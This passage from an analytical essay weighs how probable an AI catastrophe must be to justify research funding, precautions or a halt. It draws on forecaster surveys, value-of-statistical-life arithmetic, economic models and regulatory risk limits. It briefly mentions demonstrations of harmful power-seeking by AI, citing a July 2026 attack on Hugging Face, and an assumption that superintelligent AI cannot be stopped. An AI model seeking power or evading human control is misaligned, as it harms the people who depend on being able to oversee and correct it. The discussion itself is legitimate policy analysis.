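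One participant, commenting on Carlsmith's post, said that there was barely any arguing in his part of the tournament, so more discussion might have been expected to narrow the gap. The institute later brought together a smaller group of sceptics and worried people for a longer exchange. During it, the sceptics' median estimate of the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. The two groups disagreed less about longer periods, so part of their dispute was about when a catastrophe might happen.

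There is no obvious way to average results like these. The ordinary average of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%, but taking the geometric mean of the odds, as some forecasters prefer, gives a probability of 1.7%. A single figure reported in a headline as the experts' estimate may therefore depend as much on the averaging method as on the experts' views.

The institute's June 2026 survey on when AGI will arrive is relevant only to the first premise. Someone could share the median expert's view and still expect no catastrophe.

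The estimates also depend on who gives them. Carlsmith warns that the people he talks to most about AI risk are heavily selected for being worried about it, and that he is too. Specialists in AI risk usually chose the subject because they found the arguments convincing, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the arguments are right. AI researchers in general are less selected in this way, but they know most about building systems, which may not help much with the largest disagreement in the table, whether societies can recover from a disaster.

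Other people's estimates cannot supply a missing premise, but they are still useful to a reader who has examined the premises. Carlsmith suggests that much depends on how much weight each consideration gets, which is hard to argue about in writing and may be where successful forecasters have the greatest advantage. If so, their figures are evidence even when their stated reasons seem weak. Someone who arrives at 60% and learns that careful forecasters arrive at 1% should look for a mistake and probably lower their estimate. A confident sceptic who learns that careful forecasters arrive at a much higher figure should raise theirs.

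Surveys can also show what would change people's minds. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the questions most likely to move the worried group concerned alignment research, while those most likely to move the sceptics concerned lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking by AI. Near-term economic effects, though much debated, mattered little to either group. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was at least a partial demonstration of the kind the sceptics had in mind, so those who answered sincerely should now be somewhat more worried.

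## How probable a catastrophe must be to count as a serious risk

Two people can both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% and still disagree about whether to take the risk seriously, because they have different responses in mind. One may want governments to fund research into the danger, while the other wants companies to stop building advanced AI. A middle option is to let development continue but require precautions such as outside testing. Society would have to give up much more for some of these responses than for others, so a probability that justifies one may be far too low to justify another.

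### Counting only people now alive

Some people suspect that the case for any of these responses depends on counting trillions of people who may never exist. It doesn't have to. Suppose AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the United States, about 340 million people. If a life is worth $10 million, a round figure close to those American regulators use, the expected loss is

0.01 × 340,000,000 × $10 million = $34 trillion,

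slightly more than the country produces in a year. The US Department of Transportation now uses $14.2 million, which would raise the loss to $48 trillion.

Economists call this figure the value of a statistical life. They estimate it from what people pay for small reductions in danger, such as by buying bicycle helmets, and from the extra pay workers want for risky jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent an average of one death.

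The method works best for small risks, and 1% is already high for it. It implies that each American should be willing to pay $100,000 to remove a 1% risk of death, which is more than the country's annual output per person, and $10 million to avoid certain death, a sum hardly anyone has. In other ways the method may understate the loss. It treats a 1% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 3.4 million people, though many would say extinction is worse because nobody would be left to recover. The example also leaves out the other 96% of humanity and gives no weight to disempowerment that leaves everyone alive.

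Above all, it would be worth paying $34 trillion only if that removed the risk completely. If nothing could reduce the risk, it would not be worth spending anything on reducing it.

### What each response has to achieve

An action is worth its cost *C*, on average, if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by enough. In the example a certain catastrophe would be a loss of $3,400 trillion, so the fall in probability, Δ*p*, has to satisfy

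Δ*p* > *C* / $3,400 trillion.

The table applies this to three invented costs. The second is about 1% of American GDP for ten years.

| Response | Cost | Fall in probability needed | What supporters must also show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund research | $10 billion | 0.0003 percentage points | Research can find something that developers will use |
| Require precautions | $3 trillion | 0.09 percentage points | The precautions work and developers comply |
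| Halt development | $100 trillion in lost benefits | 2.9 percentage points | The halt holds everywhere, for long enough |

Even if this halt worked perfectly, it could lower a 1% risk by only one percentage point, which is not enough to justify it. The same 1% risk would justify the research if the research removed 1/3,400 of the risk. Even a 10% risk would not justify a halt that had only a 20% chance of holding.

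### Spending without longtermism

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments should do much more to prevent catastrophes even if future generations do not matter at all. They think one prominent argument from longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time, would justify too much. On that argument, the loss of future generations would be so bad that a government should accept extreme costs for a minuscule reduction in the risk, for instance by cutting pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies. Voters would not put up with this. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify far less, because it limits spending to roughly what citizens' own safety is worth to them.

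Their calculation covers nuclear war, pandemics and AI together. They list measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume that these would cut 0.1 percentage points from the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people. That would save about 181,500 American lives on average. Even with a low value of $7 million per life, and with benefits discounted at 7% a year for ten years, this reduction in risk is worth $646 billion, about $517 billion of which would go to Americans already alive.

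The 0.1-point reduction is the least certain figure. Shulman and Thornley support it by asking readers to imagine all the ways the decade might go, and suggest that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. If the true reduction were 0.05 points, the measures would be worth $323 billion and would fail this cautious test, though they would still pass with the more usual values for a life and for the discount rate that Shulman and Thornley use.

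Very little of the package, up to $10 billion, is for AI safety and governance. On the cautious values, that spending would need to lower the risk by less than 0.002 percentage points to pay for itself. Because the required reduction is so small, funding research is much easier to defend than the whole package.

### How much to spend on AI alone

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones compares AI with COVID-19. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and many experts think AI is at least as dangerous. In Jones's baseline case, the risk of extinction is 1% over about ten years, and spending could remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. Under these assumptions, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade,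 which would cut the risk to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was zero in a third of them, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

The 15.8% looks far too high on Jones's own assumptions. With GDP at $85,000 per person, it comes to about $134,000 each over ten years. In return, each person's risk of death would fall by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model seems to measure the value of life in years of income but the spending in ten-year blocks, which makes safety look ten times cheaper than it is. With the units matched, the baseline would justify no spending. The same doubt applies to the lower figure Jones gave in an interview with Gilson (2026), at least 1% of GDP or more than $310 billion a year, because it also comes from his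 modelling.

Spending may still be worthwhile, depending on how much the first few billion dollars can do. On Jones's baseline, $400 billion would lower the risk by less than 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect a reduction of at least 0.1 percentage points from the same sum, though their figure covers three dangers combined. Early money may well achieve more than Jones assumes, since a young field can start with its cheapest and most useful work. A large budget still needs a separate argument, however high the estimated probability of catastrophe.

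### How much risk the benefits could justify

A halt would also give up whatever AI might do for people. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones asks how large a one-time risk of extinction would be worth accepting for those benefits. If *U*₀ is people's expected welfare without advanced AI, and *U*₁ their expected welfare with it if they survive, the gamble is worth taking when the risk is below

1 − *U*₀/*U*₁.

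Suppose AI raised the growth of consumption from 2% to 10% a year. The highest acceptable risk of catastrophe would then depend on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. It is 35% if each doubling of consumption adds about as much to welfare as the last. It is 4.9% or 1.9% if the value falls fast enough that welfare has a ceiling and the average American is already close to it. In those two cases, even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1% or 2.6%, respectively.

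Longer lives make a much bigger difference, because extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra consumption does. If AI also halved the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200, the two lower figures would become 29% and 26.5%.

A 1% risk is below all of these limits, so it would be a poor argument for never building advanced AI. But the limits give little reason to build it immediately, because the model compares having AI now with never having it. Jones notes that it may be best to wait if the risk can be lowered first. Waiting would sacrifice much less of the benefit than giving up AI for good, although people who died in the meantime would miss the cures. The benefits may also come later than the dangers. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that faster growth requires machines to take over the vast majority of the tasks that limit it, whereas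 an AI that was superhuman only at software could already help someone hack a virology lab.

In the model, poor people should accept more risk than rich people because they have more to gain, but a few companies are making the choice for everybody.

### What regulators tolerate in other industries

Regulators in other fields have had to set numerical limits on acceptable risk. For large airliners, the US Federal Aviation Administration expects any catastrophic failure to have a probability of about one in a billion or less per hour of flight. Britain's Health and Safety Executive sets the limit of tolerable risk at a 1-in-1,000 chance of death per year for workers, and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have to bear a risk for the wider good. It regards a yearly risk below about one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, whoever creates the risk has to keep reducing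 it until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

A 1% chance of dying from AI within ten years is about 1 in 1,000 a year. That is ten times the limit Britain's Health and Safety Executive sets for the public, and equal to its limit for workers in dangerous jobs, who are paid and can leave. The Executive's limit for a single accident that kills 50 people or more is 1 in 5,000 a year. The AI risk in this example would be five times as high, and the disaster could kill billions.

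The comparison is less useful for deciding what to require of AI developers. Engineers can estimate how often an aircraft will fail from tests of its parts and millions of flights, but there is no record of AI catastrophes to estimate from. No developer could show that its risk was below one in a billion, so a regulator who required such proof would in effect ban the technology. Flying was once far more dangerous than it is now, and governments made airlines safer without closing them. The British and American limits are therefore good evidence that a 1% risk calls for strict precautions, but weaker evidence that it calls for a halt.

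### Tiny probabilities and vast losses

Some critics object that the case for AI risk multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous loss. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back the next day with a huge reward. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying. But however small Pascal thinks the chance is that the mugger will keep his word, the mugger can promise a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

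The small probability alone does not make this absurd. The chance of dying on a short drive is well below one in a million, and wearing a seat belt is still sensible. The problem with Pascal's reasoning is that he has no evidence for the probability he picks and that the reward has no limit.

If only people now alive are counted, the possible loss is limited. At Thorstad's estimate of one in five million for Carlsmith's scenario, the expected loss is 68 American lives, valued at $680 million. That might justify a modest research programme that could remove much of the risk, but not a heavy burden on a whole industry. Counting enough future people would make even the smallest probability decisive, which is the problem of Pascal's mugging again. Shulman and Thornley find much the same fault in the longtermist argument.

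The British limits give a rough guide to when the objection applies. An annual risk of one in a million adds up to about 0.001% over ten years, and an annual risk of 1 in 10,000 adds up to about 0.1%. Below 0.001%, the objection is a good reason to reject anything expensive, especially if the probability is little more than a guess. Above 0.1%, it has hardly any force, because societies already act on risks of that size. In between, its strength depends largely on the quality of the evidence.

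The objection can also apply to a proposed remedy. Someone who puts the risk at 10% can still reasonably refuse to fund a project if its chance of making a difference is estimated at one in a billion, with no particular evidence for that estimate.

### Who has to prove what

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to compare the arguments of guests on a popular podcast. They found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk differ mainly in their forecasts and their views about causes, and less in their values. Better evidence could therefore settle much of the dispute. But some decisions cannot wait for that evidence, so people argue about which side bears the burden of proof in the meantime.

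A popular rule is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Thorstad applies a similar standard to policy, saying that the unprecedented international concern about AI needs a "correspondingly strong argument". The rule is sound as a claim about probability. If a claim has a prior probability of 1 in 10,000, evidence that multiplies its odds by 100 raises its probability to only about 1%. But the claim that a catastrophe has at least a 1% chance of happening is much less extraordinary than the claim that it will happen. Someone who denies the weaker claim also needs evidence, because they are more than 99% sure that there will be no catastrophe.

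The post *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence* argues that AI risk is the ordinary claim because it follows from five "axioms". One of these is that nobody can stop an AI once it is more intelligent than people. A commenter replied that everyone thinks their own conclusion follows naturally from the evidence, so no claim would count as extraordinary by this standard. The commenter is right, and the axiom about stopping AI assumes much of what the affirmative case has to show.

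Cappelen and colleagues think the burden is on optimists to explain how humanity will survive. That is a fair demand of anyone nearly certain of survival, but it is too much to ask of someone who thinks only that one of the four survival stories will probably come true. Such a person need not know which one, just as someone who has applied for four jobs can expect an offer without knowing which employer will make it.

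Another view is that whoever imposes a risk must show that it is acceptable. A drug company has to show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. AI developers may be exposing billions of people to a risk they never agreed to, so a similar rule seems fair. The rule cannot require proof of zero risk, because nobody could provide that for any technology.

The choice of regulation also shifts the burden. Cappelen and colleagues contrast licensing, which requires a developer to satisfy a regulator before releasing a system, with liability, which lets the developer release it but makes them pay for any accident. Liability works only if the victims can sue and the developer can afford to pay. Neither would be true after an existential catastrophe, so liability cannot be the only safeguard.

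The evidence needed for a decision can depend on how much harm a mistake would do. The police need less evidence to search a house than a jury needs to convict its owner, because a mistaken search does less harm. A mistaken research grant wastes some money, so applicants should only have to show that the danger is credible and that the work might help. A company that wants to release a more powerful system should have to show much more, because its mistake could be irreversible and would mostly harm others. Those who want to halt all development for decades also need strong evidence, because a halt would deny possible cures to patients who had no say in it. A short pause after a serious accident needs less, because governments can end it if the fear turns out to be mistaken.
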